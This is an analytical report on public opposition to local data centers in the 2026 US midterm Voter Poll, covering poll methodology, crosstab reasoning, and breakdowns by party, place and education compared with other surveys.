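# Opposition to local data centers among 2026 US midterm voters, by party, place and demographic group

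## The 2026 voter poll and its question about data centers

In a survey of voters in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, 76 percent opposed having a data center built in their community. Democrats took both chambers of Congress in those elections (Quarshie, 2026, *Shifting demographics helped Democrats win big*). The research firm SSRS ran the survey, which it calls the Voter Poll. The main US news organizations share it, and each publishes the results under its own name, often as an "exit poll". *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review of the year's polls and local votes on data centers, cites 76 percent from both NBC News and CBS News, and "about three-quarters" from the Associated Press (AP).

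A data center is a building full of computers that runs online services and AI models and uses large amounts of electricity. Demand for AI has led to a surge in construction. In June 2026, more than 200 data centers were being built in competitive House districts alone, according to *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026).

### Why people object to one nearby

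Electricity bills are the most common worry. In late October, OpenAI paid the polling firm TrueDot.ai to survey 1,952 registered voters. Lundry reports that 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their concern about data centers, 15 percent named harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid, and 13 percent water use. Other polls found much more worry about bills because they asked about it directly and did not make people choose among concerns. *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (Brookings, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates.

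Water is an issue because computers give off heat and many data centers use water for cooling. The cooling equipment is also noisy. Data centers also take up land, often farmland. The proposed Stratos data center in Box Elder County, Utah, which drew a protest at the state capitol in May, would cover about 40,000 acres, or more than 60 square miles. Most projects are much smaller, but even a modest one can be the largest thing in a small town.

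Some of the opposition is about AI or the companies that make it. Brookings argues that data centers have become a proxy for fears about lost jobs and for resentment of technology billionaires, partly because data centers need local permits, while residents have little say over what AI companies release. This seems plausible, and it means that people who say they oppose a local data center can have quite different complaints. Someone worried about power bills might accept a data center in return for a guarantee on rates, but someone who distrusts AI probably would not.

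### How the Voter Poll works

SSRS conducts the poll for ABC News, the AP, CBS News, CNN, Fox News Media, NBC News and MS Now. Verasight (2026), a survey company that supplies many of the interviews, wrote that the news organizations "pooled their resources" for the 2025 edition, which covered only a few places. The networks wrote that year's questionnaire together, according to SSRS's methods statement (2025).

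*What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), an AP explainer published by WGAU, describes two sets of interviews that SSRS planned for 2026. From October 22 to November 3, SSRS surveyed people in all 50 states online and by telephone, aiming for about 75,000. On Election Day it also sent interviewers to polling places in 15 states, including Ohio, Texas, Pennsylvania and Georgia, to survey about 25,000 more.

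Respondents to the 50-state survey came from several sources. SSRS picked some at random from state voter files, invited them by mail, and phoned some who did not respond. Others belong to the SSRS Opinion Panel, a standing group recruited mainly through random samples of home addresses. Most came from Verasight, which finds some of its members at random and others through online advertising, then checks that they are registered to vote. Verasight (2026) reported contributing 52,414 interviews, more than two-thirds of the planned 75,000.

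Pollsters contacted anyone who had not yet voted when first interviewed again between 5 p.m. on Monday and the close of polls on Tuesday, to confirm whether, how and for whom they had voted. The polling-place interviews follow the older exit-poll method, described in ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026). An interviewer stands outside a randomly selected precinct and approaches voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or ninth person. Those who agree fill out a short confidential questionnaire and put it in a box.

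On the morning of November 4, the results table in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed up to about 79,700 respondents per question. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) gives about 80,000. Both figures are well short of the 100,000 planned interviews; some of the gap is probably people who answered before the election and then did not vote.

ABC's table has only about 39,500 respondents for other questions. Nearly everyone answered the questions on age, race, education and party, while about half answered those on union membership, military service and children at home. Pollsters often split a sample to cover more subjects without lengthening each voter's questionnaire, which is probably what happened here.

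Even 80,000 interviews do not automatically resemble the electorate, so SSRS weights them. A weight sets how many people each respondent counts for. If voters under 30 are 11 percent of the electorate but only 5.5 percent of the interviews, each of them counts double. In 2025 SSRS did this in several steps:

1. It adjusted its random samples to match each state's registered voters on age, gender, race, education, past vote, region and other traits.
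2. It added the Verasight interviews and adjusted the combined sample to the same targets. Where differences remained, it also used measures other than demographics from the random samples, in case people who join panels through advertisements differ from everyone else.
3. It corrected the polling-place interviews for voters who refused, using the sex, age and race that interviewers had noted.
4. It blended everything so that absentee, early and Election Day voters each had their estimated share of the electorate.

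After the polls close, pollsters adjust the results once more to match the actual vote count, and ABC News confirmed that this applied in 2026 too. The adjustment matters for the data center figure because Democrats opposed local data centers more often than Republicans did, so a sample with too many Democrats would exaggerate the opposition. Matching the actual vote removes much of that error, but it doesn't correct for any difference in views on data centers between Republicans who take surveys and those who don't.

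Some evidence suggests that the method accurately measures support for candidates. Verasight compared its own part of the 2025 poll with the official results and found an average error of 1.5 percentage points, with no error above 2.6. The data center question can't be checked this way, because there is no official count of how many Americans would oppose a data center in their community.

### One survey under several names

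The NBC, AP and CBS polls that Lundry calls "three Election Day voter surveys" are the same survey. SSRS (2026) and the AP's explainer both list all seven news organizations as partners in the 2026 Voter Poll. The AP publishes the results as "The AP Voter Poll". CBS publishes them as "CBS News exit polls", though a note with its 2025 results says that SSRS did the polling for the whole group (CBS News, 2025).

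The AP's numbers are easy to mistake for a separate check because, until recently, they were one. In the general elections from 2018 to 2024, the AP used its own survey, AP VoteCast, while other networks relied on an exit poll by Edison Research. The Voter Poll merges the two approaches, and SSRS describes 2026 as the first general election in a decade in which the networks and the AP have worked together this way.

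The figures of 76 percent, 76 percent and "about three-quarters" are one measurement rounded differently, so their agreement is no reason to trust the number more. CNN also belongs to the group, and its figure comes from the same interviews. Independent support has to come from other firms' surveys or from actual votes on data centers.

### What the question measured

The question was whether voters opposed a data center in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed "having one built in their community". It does not specify the answer options. Voters may have had a choice between support and opposition, or a scale with strong and mild versions of each. If they had a scale, the 76 percent would combine people who would fight a project with people who would merely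 prefer it elsewhere.

At most 24 percent of voters would welcome a data center. That is the share who did not express opposition, and it could include people who were unsure or skipped the question. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey that Brookings cites, only 14 percent said they would be willing to live close to one. The question and the respondents were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the result is a reason to doubt that active support reached 24 percent.

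The words "in their community" matter a great deal, because voters' answers depend on how close to home the question places the data center. Lundry recounts that Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers in three ways. They split evenly, 40 percent to 40 percent, on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed one in their own town. Many of the 76 percent may have no objection to data centers in general, so the figure does not measure opposition to the industry or to AI.

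### Sampling error, and why the numbers move

A survey of some voters will differ by chance from a survey of all of them. The usual measure of this is the margin of sampling error, the distance within which the result should fall in 95 out of 100 such samples:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people who answered, and d is the "design effect", which accounts for the uncertainty that weighting adds. In 2025 SSRS used a design effect of 1.75 for New Jersey, New York City and Virginia. At that value, the margin on a result of 76 percent is about 0.4 points if the whole 2026 sample got the data center question, and about 0.6 if half of it did. A national sample could well have a larger design effect, but even one three times as large would keep the margin under one point. So it hardly matters for the national total which half of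 the questionnaire the item was on.

The margin of error grows as groups get smaller. For an answer near 75 percent, the SSRS statement gives a margin of 1.8 points with 4,000 voters, 3.6 with 1,000, 7.1 with 250 and 11.2 with 100. Asian voters, at 4 percent of the electorate in ABC's table, would come to very roughly 3,200 people in the full sample and 1,600 in half of it, enough for a margin of two or three points. Asian voters in a single state might number only a few dozen, so a percentage for them would mean very little. Comparisons between groups are less certain, because the difference includes the sampling error of both. If each group has 1,000 people and a margin of 3.6 points, the margin on the difference is about 5.

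These margins are also somewhat less reliable than they look, because they are calculated as if the sample were random, and much of the Voter Poll's sample is not. SSRS acknowledges that statisticians have no agreed way to calculate a margin for a mixed sample of this kind, and that the wording and order of questions can add further errors. Such errors would have to be large to put the 76 percent majority in doubt, but a three-point difference between two age groups is much less certain.

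The poll's figures also change after they first appear. News organizations could publish nothing from the poll before 5 p.m. Eastern time on Election Day, when people in much of the country were still voting, and the earliest numbers rest on estimates of who will turn out, which can be wrong. SSRS's *Modeling the 2025 Electorate and Weighting a Multimode Voter Poll* found that the firm's 2025 results at poll close were more accurate when it modeled the electorate on 2017 than when it used 2021. As votes come in, the weights change, and every percentage in the poll can shift, including those unrelated to candidates. CBS News (2026) noted on its election-night page that results would keep updating through the night. When two outlets differ by a point on the same question, the most likely explanation is that they took their numbers at different times, and the later version is usually better.

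### How to read a crosstab

Most of the Voter Poll's evidence about data centers comes from crosstabs, tables that split the answers to one question by the answers to another. The most common mistake in reading them is to lose track of which group a percentage describes. The House vote by race, from the ABC News table, shows how much two similar-sounding percentages can differ. The last column is calculated from the other two.

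| Group | Share of all voters | Share of the group who voted Democratic | Share of Democratic voters who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 48% | 64% |
| Black | 9% | 89% | 15% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 10% | 62% | 11% |
| Asian | 4% | 70% | 5% |
| Other | 5% | 53% | 5% |

Almost nine in ten Black voters backed Democrats, but only about one in seven Democratic voters was Black. White voters narrowly preferred Republicans but still made up nearly two-thirds of Democratic voters, because there were so many more of them.

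In the CBS figures that Lundry quotes, 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Republicans were 33 percent of voters, so Republican opponents were about 20 percent of the electorate. Overall, 76 percent of voters were opposed, which means that about 27 percent of opponents were Republican. CBS News reported both that most Republicans opposed a local data center and that most opponents voted for Democrats. These findings are consistent because the first is a share of all Republicans and the second is a share of all opponents.

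## How opposition divided among Democrats, independents and Republicans

Most Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but opposition was much higher among Democrats than Republicans. Lundry, citing CBS's version of the Voter Poll, reports that 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed. CBS News itself confirms that most Republicans were opposed. The three percentages, weighted by group size, are also consistent with the overall figure of 76 percent.

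Voters reported on the questionnaire whether they usually thought of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican, or "independent or something else", regardless of how they had just voted. Someone who identified as a Republican but voted for a Democrat this year therefore counts as a Republican.

Sampling error can't explain the differences between the groups. Each group was about a third of the electorate, so even if only half the sample got the data center question, about 13,000 people in each group answered it. With the design effect that SSRS used in 2025, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points on the Republican figure and about 1.3 points on the 25-point gap between Republicans and Democrats.

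### Who the opponents were

The calculation that put Republicans at about 27 percent of opponents also gives the shares for Democrats and independents. Democrats were 34 percent of voters in ABC News' table of November 4, so Democratic opponents were 0.34 × 0.87, or 29.6 percent, of all voters. Independent opponents were 25.7 percent and Republican opponents 20.5 percent. The total is 75.8 percent, which rounds to the published 76. Dividing each group's number by 75.8 gives its share of opponents. The last column of the table gives each group's share of the 24 percent of voters who did not express opposition.

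| Party | Share of all voters | Opposed a local data center | Opponents, as a share of all voters | Share of opponents | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34% | 87% | 29.6% | 39% | 18% |
| Independents | 33% | 78% | 25.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Republicans | 33% | 62% | 20.5% | 27% | 52% |

No network published these shares of the opponents, which were calculated from rounded figures. Rounding alone could move each one by up to about a point. The party shares date from the morning after the election, two days before CBS News published its article, and SSRS may have adjusted its weights in between. Neither problem is large enough to change the order of the groups.

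Democrats were the largest group of opponents, but about 61 percent of the people who opposed a local data center did not call themselves Democrats. Seventy percent of voters who were not Democrats opposed one.

The voters who did not object were more Republican. Just over half were Republicans and fewer than one in five were Democrats. A developer looking for local allies would therefore do better among Republicans, even though most Republicans would oppose the project.

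### What changes when leaners count with their party

Most independents will say they prefer one party if a pollster presses them. ABC News also published a version of the party question that counts these leaners with the party they prefer. In that version, Democrats were 48 percent of voters, Republicans 44 percent and independents 8 percent. The original 33 percent who were independents therefore included 14 percent of voters who leaned Democratic and 11 percent who leaned Republican.

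Seventy-eight percent of independents opposed local data centers, closer to the share of Democrats than of Republicans. Their political leanings help explain this, since more of them leaned Democratic than Republican and they voted for Democratic House candidates by 56 percent to 39.

The same 87, 78 and 62 percent may not hold for these new groups, even though applying them gives a total of 75.3 percent, close to 76. The 87 percent describes people who called themselves Democrats when first asked, which excludes leaners. Republican leaners declined to call themselves Republicans when first asked, and they may well care less about what the party's leaders think of data centers.

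The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. If 87 percent of Democratic leaners, 62 percent of Republican leaners and 78 percent of the remaining independents were opposed, the figure for all independents would be 76.5 percent instead of 78.

Leaners' views on data centers would settle the question, but they are not available, so each row below uses a different assumption about them. Every row keeps the figure for all independents at 78 percent.

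| Assumption about leaners | Democrats and leaners opposed | Republicans and leaners opposed | Gap | Democratic side's share of opponents | Republican side's share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They had the same views as other independents (78% opposed) | 84% | 66% | 18 points | 53% | 38% |
| 85% of Democratic leaners and 70% of Republican leaners opposed | 86% | 64% | 22 points | 55% | 37% |
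| They had the same views as the party they leaned toward | 87% | 62% | 25 points | 55% | 36% |

The last row can be right only if 84 percent of independents with no lean were opposed, almost as high a share as among Democrats. That seems a bit high, so the true gap with leaners included was probably somewhat smaller than 25 points.

Under all of these assumptions, counting independents who lean Democratic as Democrats raises the Democratic share of opponents from 39 percent to a majority. Whether most opponents were Democrats therefore depends on how leaners are classified, and anyone who makes the claim either way ought to say which definition they are using.

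A majority of Republicans opposed local data centers whether or not independents who lean Republican are counted with them. Even if every Democratic leaner and every independent with no lean opposed a data center, they would account for only 22 of the 25.7 points of independent opposition, and the other 3.7 points would have to be Republican leaners. Adding those to the 20.5 points of opposition from Republicans gives 24.2 out of 44, so at least 55 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners together were opposed.

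It is uncertain which definition CBS used for its figures. The phrase "self-identified Republicans" in the CBS News article suggests that CBS counted leaners as independents. That definition also gives the total closer to 76 percent, but the two totals, 75.8 and 75.3 percent, are too close together to settle the question, given the rounding.

Pollsters differ on whether to count independents who lean toward a party as members of it, so it is risky to compare "Republicans" across surveys. Change Research (2026) reported separately on "pure independents" in an April survey, which suggests that it grouped leaners with the parties. Its finding that 53 to 55 percent of Republicans opposed local construction may therefore describe a broader group than the Voter Poll's 62 percent does.

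### "Bipartisan" and "partisan"

During much of 2026, journalists and researchers described opinion on data centers as either bipartisan or polarized, or in similar terms. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented a poll about AI's effects on the environment as a rare case of agreement. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers called local opposition "bipartisan" based on an August survey in which 52 percent of Republicans were opposed. But Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, described attitudes that had become more "politically polarized" over six months.

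Opposition to data centers can be called bipartisan because opponents were a majority in both parties. The case is stronger because the Republican opponents can't all have been moderates. In ABC News' table, conservative Republicans were 24 percent of voters, and moderate and liberal Republicans were only 9 percent. Republican opponents of data centers were 20.5 percent of voters. Even if they included every moderate and liberal Republican, the other opponents, 11.5 percent of voters, must have been conservatives, which is 48 percent of all conservative Republicans.

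The same reasoning works for supporters of MAGA, President Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. Republicans who considered themselves MAGA were 20 percent of voters, and other Republicans were 13 percent. At least 37 percent of the MAGA Republicans must have opposed a local data center, and the share was that low only if all the other Republicans opposed one too. If the others had opposed one at the same rate as independents, 78 percent, the MAGA figure would be about 52 percent. A CNBC survey in October also found that more MAGA supporters opposed a data center within 10 miles of home than favored one, 40 percent to 29 percent, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

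Opposition was bipartisan but much stronger among Democrats, 87 percent of whom were opposed, compared with 62 percent of Republicans. If voters in a community followed the national figures for their party, 38 percent of voters in an all-Republican town would not oppose a proposal, enough for a real argument at a council meeting, compared with 13 percent in an all-Democratic town.

Most Democrats and most Republicans opposed local data centers, so the issue was not partisan in the usual sense of the two parties taking opposite sides. The 25-point gap between them was still wide. If Democrats had been no more opposed than Republicans, at 62 percent, overall opposition would have been 67 percent instead of 76. Even if independents had also been at 62 percent, a clear majority would have been opposed.

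So "Democrats drive opposition" would be a misleading summary of the Voter Poll if it suggests that the opposition would collapse without them. It may have described the POLITICO survey in July more fairly, because Long and Blaeser were also writing about a change over time. Polarization can increase while both parties move in the same direction, if one moves faster. Parks (2026), in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, reported that month that opposition to data centers near people's homes had risen across the spectrum since January, with Democrats in the lead. That description fits the November result better than either "bipartisan" or "partisan" alone.

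### Republican voters and Republican lawmakers

CBS News found that Republicans who opposed a local data center still "predominantly voted for Republican candidates."

Most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted for a Republican House candidate. In ABC News' table, 93 percent of Republicans voted for a Republican House candidate and 6 percent for a Democrat. Sixty-two percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. Even if the 7 percent who didn't vote Republican were all opponents, at least 55 of every 62 Republican opponents, or about 89 percent, voted Republican.

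Lawmakers tended to take a different view from the people voting for them. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on the magazine's AI Policy Scorecard, which used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member of Congress from 1, for an AI skeptic, to 5, for an AI booster. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64, slightly to the booster side of the midpoint of 3, and Democrats averaged 1.97, somewhat further to the skeptic side.

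| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who opposed a data center in their community | 87% | 62% |
| Average score of members of Congress on data centers (1 = skeptic, 5 = booster) | 1.97 | 3.64 |

Data centers were the only category in Newsweek's scorecard in which party predicted where a member stood. In the other four categories (safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security), the two parties' averages were close together. That is a little odd, because data centers are the part of AI policy on which PBS News and others had found the public relatively united.

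The contrast between the scorecard and the Voter Poll is real but easy to exaggerate, because the two measured different things. Members of Congress mostly vote and speak about data centers as a national industry, while the poll asked voters about a data center in their own community. The Republican members' average score of 3.64 is also not a percentage, and it could mean either that most of them were mildly in favor or that enthusiasts outweighed doubters.

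Many Republican voters seem to view national and local construction differently. In Change Research's April survey, between 47 and 52 percent of Republicans supported building data centers nationally, although a majority opposed building them locally. A Republican senator who wants more data centers in the United States could therefore be representing those supporters accurately on the national question. Part of the gap between Republican voters and lawmakers may come from comparing voters' views on local construction with lawmakers' views on national construction. Democrats' views differed less between the two levels, because only 23 to 24 percent supported construction even nationally.

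Trump's position is harder to reconcile with Republican opinion, because he addressed local data centers directly. In August, according to Newsweek, he posted that the only reason for communities not to want data centers was if they wanted "to end up being backwards and poor". In the Voter Poll, 62 percent of Republicans opposed local data centers, as did at least a third of voters who considered themselves both Republican and MAGA.

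Late in the campaign, Republicans in Congress responded to one of the complaints with the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Jon Husted, an Ohio senator running for reelection, sponsored it. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have let Republicans keep supporting data centers while promising voters that someone else would pay for the upgrades.

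## How opposition varied by state, type of community and demographic group

Majorities of urban, suburban and rural voters opposed a data center in their community, according to Lundry's summary of CBS's version of the Voter Poll. In the AP's version, majorities were opposed in both red and blue states, and CBS News reported "big majorities" opposed in every Senate battleground. The percentages behind these statements have not been found.

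A few figures for comparison come from other firms' surveys. Fox News (2026) asked Ohio voters between May 28 and June 1 for their views on having an AI data center built in their area. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) covers a national July survey about data centers in or near people's communities. The New Jersey figure is from the Stockton University poll that asked about people's own towns.

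| Place | Voter Poll, November | Opposition in other surveys |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76% | 63% (Emerson College Polling, July) |
| Urban areas | Majority | Not found |
| Suburban areas | Majority | Not found |
| Rural areas | Majority | Not found |
| Red states | Majority | Not found |
| Blue states | Majority | Not found |
| Senate battlegrounds | Large majority in each | Not found for the group |
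| Ohio | Percentage not found | 65% (Fox News, May–June) |
| New Jersey | Percentage not found | 65% (Stockton University) |

The two columns are not a before-and-after comparison, because the surveys worded the question differently and interviewed different people.

Given the results by party, majorities in both red and blue states were almost certain to oppose a local data center. In a heavily Republican state, where 50 percent of voters are Republicans, 30 percent independents and 20 percent Democrats, 72 percent would be opposed if each group had the same views as it does nationally. If the Republican and Democratic shares were swapped, the figure would be 79 percent. With independents' and Democrats' views unchanged, opposition in the Republican state would fall below half only if fewer than one in five of its Republicans were opposed, compared with 62 percent nationally.

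The same reasoning applies to rural areas, but there is more reason to think that living in one changes people's views. Developers often want rural land, so rural voters are more likely to have a real project in mind when they answer. That could increase opposition, or reduce it where people expect jobs and tax revenue. Lundry's summary that a majority of rural voters were opposed is also consistent with very different levels of opposition. Suppose a fifth of voters were rural and 55 percent of them were opposed. Opposition among everyone else would then have to be 81 percent to produce the national total, and rural voters would be much less hostile than the rest. If 85 percent of rural voters were opposed, they would be the most hostile group.

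### Ohio

Ohio was an unusual place to ask about data centers in 2026 because the debate there was already well advanced. The state had 125 local data center moratoriums and 21 local measures on the November ballot, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026). Democrat Sherrod Brown, who was trying to unseat Senator Husted, ran an ad calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio", according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). Much of the construction was in Republican territory. University of Cincinnati professor David Niven said data centers had "spread like the plague across rural Ohio", according to Stanton's *Map Shows Where Data Centers Are Being Built in Ohio* (2026).

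Even so, Ohio voters do not seem to have been much more opposed than voters in the rest of the country, at least in early summer. The Fox News survey found 65 percent against a data center in their area and 32 percent in favor. Seven weeks later, Emerson's national survey, which counted some people as neutral, found 63 percent opposed.

Fox News also found that 41 percent of Ohio voters were strongly opposed and only 9 percent strongly in favor. That means 63 percent of opponents felt strongly, compared with 28 percent of supporters. Opponents would probably make up more than 65 percent of the people an Ohio town council hears from, since people with strong feelings are more likely to come to meetings.

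For November, the available Voter Poll result is about how the opponents voted. CBS News reported on election night that Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown. Neither the exact split nor the vote among supporters of a local data center has turned up, but the election result limits what they could have been. Brown won by 50 percent to 45 in ABC News' count, with nearly all votes reported. That 50 percent has to be the average of Brown's share among opponents and Brown's share among everyone else, weighted by the size of the two groups:

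50 = (share opposed × Brown's share of opponents) + (share not opposed × Brown's share of everyone else)

The table shows the solution for the 65 percent opposition that Fox News found in Ohio and the 76 percent that the Voter Poll found nationally. "Everyone else" includes both supporters and people who were unsure.

| If Brown won this share of opponents | Share of everyone else, if 65% were opposed | Share of everyone else, if 76% were opposed |
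|---|---|---|
| 52% | 46% | 44% |
| 55% | 41% | 34% |
| 60% | 31% | 18% |
| 65% | 22% | 3% |

If opposition to local data centers in Ohio was near the national level, Brown can't have won opponents by a landslide. Even if he had won 60 percent of them, he would have won only 18 percent of all other voters, which is very low for a candidate who won the state. His share of opponents was more likely in the mid-50s.

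Nationally, most opponents also voted for Democrats. Democrats won about 54 percent of the House vote in ABC News' table, and the party figures imply that they won between 53 and 66 percent of opponents, depending on how opponents and non-opponents within each party voted. If opponents and non-opponents in the same party voted alike, Democrats won 59 percent of opponents and 38 percent of everyone else, a gap of 21 points. In Ohio, where 76 percent were opposed, the same gap would mean that Brown won 55 percent of opponents and 34 percent of everyone else. The limited Ohio data are therefore consistent with the national pattern, shifted about four points toward the Republicans.

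Opponents were so numerous that a winning candidate was also likely to win among them. If opponents were 76 percent of the electorate and Brown had lost them to Husted by one point, he would have needed a 24-point lead among everyone else to win by five points overall. The difference in Brown's margin between the two groups would be more revealing, especially if he did better among Republican opponents than among other Republicans.

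### Sex, age, race and income

We found no Voter Poll figures for opposition by sex, age, race, education or income. ABC News published tables showing how these groups voted for the House. PBS News also used the AP's version of the data to report on House voting, finding for example that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to back Trump in 2024.

A group's vote is a bad guide to its opinion of data centers. Among Republicans, 93 percent voted Republican, but 62 percent opposed a data center nearby. White men without a college degree voted Republican by 64 percent to 34, which therefore doesn't show that most of them were fine with one.

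The size of a group does reveal something, however it voted. Only 24 percent of voters did not express opposition. Women were 53 percent of voters, so even if every person who did not object was a woman, women who did object would still be 29 percent of all voters. That is 55 percent of women. The general formula is:

minimum share opposed = (group's share of voters − 24) ÷ group's share of voters

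| Group | Share of all voters | Minimum share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | 55% |
| Men | 46% | 48% |
| White | 72% | 67% |
| Non-White | 28% | 14% |
| 45 and over | 70% | 66% |
| Under 45 | 30% | 20% |
| No college degree | 53% | 55% |
| College graduates | 47% | 49% |
| Income under $100,000 | 58% | 59% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 42% | 43% |

These figures are minimums, and the true figures are almost certainly higher. They don't show which groups were more opposed. The minimum for women is higher than the minimum for men only because more women voted. Rounding could move most of the minimums by a point or two, and those for the smallest groups by a little more. There is no minimum for Black, Hispanic or Asian voters, or for people under 30, because each group was less than 24 percent of the electorate.

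The table does show that majorities of women, White voters, voters aged 45 and over, voters without a college degree and voters with incomes under $100,000 opposed a local data center. Opposition was therefore not confined to young people or well-paid graduates.

Differences in party affiliation between men and women would have produced only a small gap in their views on data centers. ABC News' table divides each sex by party, and shows, for example, that 22 percent of voters were Democratic women and 12 percent were Democratic men. If men and women in the same party had identical views on data centers, 77 percent of women and 75 percent of men would have been opposed. The real gap may have been larger, or men may have been more opposed than women, but something other than party would have to explain a large gap.

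Texas Politics Project's *In general, do you support or oppose the construction* (2026) breaks down responses to a June survey question about "a data center in your community" by race, gender, location, age and education. Similar tables are missing nationally. The Texas tables would be a useful check on any national figures, though only for one state.

### Education

Emerson's survey has the clearest demographic result available. The firm interviewed 1,100 likely voters on July 19 and 20. According to its summary, it asked whether they supported or opposed data centers "being built in or near their community", which is slightly broader than the Voter Poll's "in their community". Sixty-three percent were opposed, 27 percent supportive and 10 percent neutral.

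Opposition had been 42 percent in December 2025, with 33 percent in support, which leaves 25 percent neutral. Support then fell by six points and the neutral share by 15. Most of the increase in opposition seems to have come from people who had been neutral rather than from former supporters, but Emerson's figures can't confirm this because they don't follow the same people over time.

The increase was much larger among people with degrees:

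| Education | Opposed, December 2025 | Opposed, July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 28% | 37% | +9 |
| College degree | 47% | 72% | +25 |
| Postgraduate degree | 52% | 79% | +27 |
| All likely voters | 42% | 63% | +21 |

Among people with a high school education, 37 percent opposed having a data center nearby, and some of the other 63 percent were neutral.

Emerson warns that its subgroup results are less precise than its overall results, which have a margin of error of 2.9 points. If a quarter of the sample had only a high school education, that group would include about 275 people and have a margin of about six points, before allowing for weighting. The 42-point difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be sampling error. The nine-point increase among people with a high school education is much less certain, because the margin on a change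 between two samples of that size is about eight points.

Emerson's summary leaves out people who attended college without earning a bachelor's degree. If Emerson's sample had the same mix of education levels as the Voter Poll, about 64 percent of this group must have been opposed for the overall figure to be 63 percent. That would put them much closer to college graduates than to people who stopped at high school.

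Emerson's July figure of 37 percent is hard to reconcile with the November result. People with a high school education or less were 23 percent of voters in ABC News' table. If only 37 percent of them opposed a local data center, 88 percent of all other voters would have had to oppose one to reach the national figure of 76 percent. That is higher than the figure for Democrats, even though those other voters include many Republicans. Either opposition rose considerably among less educated voters between July and November, or Emerson's figure was too low, or both.

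#### Could it just be party?

People with more education were more likely to vote Democratic in 2026, and Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers. Party could therefore explain some of the education gap in opposition.

Party can't account for all of the 42-point education gap that Emerson found. In ABC News' table, 66 percent of voters with advanced degrees and 43 percent of high school graduates voted for Democrats, a difference of 23 points. Vote is only a rough stand-in for party, but if Democrats were 25 points more opposed than Republicans, as in the Voter Poll, that difference would produce an education gap of about six points. Even if every Democrat opposed a data center and no Republican did, the gap would be only about 23 points.

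This assumes that party and education were related in roughly the same way in Emerson's July sample as in November. The overall party balance was at least similar, with Democrats ahead by 53 percent to 42 in Emerson's poll of the race for Congress. But if the high school graduates in the sample were unrepresentative, they could produce a gap that neither party nor education explains.

Separating the effects of party and education would require figures for opposition among Democrats, independents and Republicans with and without a college degree. If graduates were no more opposed than non-graduates within each group, party would explain the education gap. If graduates were more opposed within each group, education would matter in its own right, or something associated with it would, such as income or the kind of place where graduates live. The same figures would also show whether Democrats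 were more opposed than Republicans with the same education.

Emerson's survey of 1,100 people is too small to compare six groups well, because they would average about 180 people each, with margins of error of at least six points. The Voter Poll is large enough. Even if only half its respondents got the data center question, the six groups would average more than 6,000 people, with margins of error between one and two points. By the same calculation as before, party alone should make college graduates in that poll about four points more opposed than other voters, so a gap of 10 or 15 points would be good evidence that something besides party was involved.

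## How party differences looked in other 2026 surveys

Other pollsters also asked Americans about local data centers in 2026, and by summer they too found more opposition than support, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to be opposed. Most found less total opposition than the Voter Poll's 76 percent, and their results differed on whether a majority of Republicans were opposed.

Of the national surveys in the table below, Gallup's came closest. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports 71 percent opposed and 27 percent in favor. Gallup published the report on May 13 but did the interviews from March 2 to 18.

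Later surveys mostly found less opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) put opposition at 61 percent in early summer, and YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) covers a late August poll for The Economist. In an October CNBC survey quoted by Political Wire, 63 percent did not want a data center within 10 miles of home. The same month, POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reported that 50 percent opposed one within three miles. After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported 57 percent opposition among likely voters.

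In an AP-NORC survey conducted in July, about 6 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, wanted to limit the number of new data centers. PBS News presented this as a rare case of agreement in a September report, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). The result does not measure local opposition, because someone could want fewer data centers nationwide and still accept one nearby.

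| Survey | Interviews | Population | Question | Neutral or unsure | Total | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | General public | "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | No neutral option; about 2% gave no opinion | 71% opposed, 27% in favor | Majority opposed in each; strongly opposed: Democrats 56%, independents 48%, Republicans 39% |
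| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Adult citizens | New data centers "in their area" | 25% neither | 61% opposed, 14% in favor | Opposed: Democrats 69%, independents 53%, Republicans 54% |
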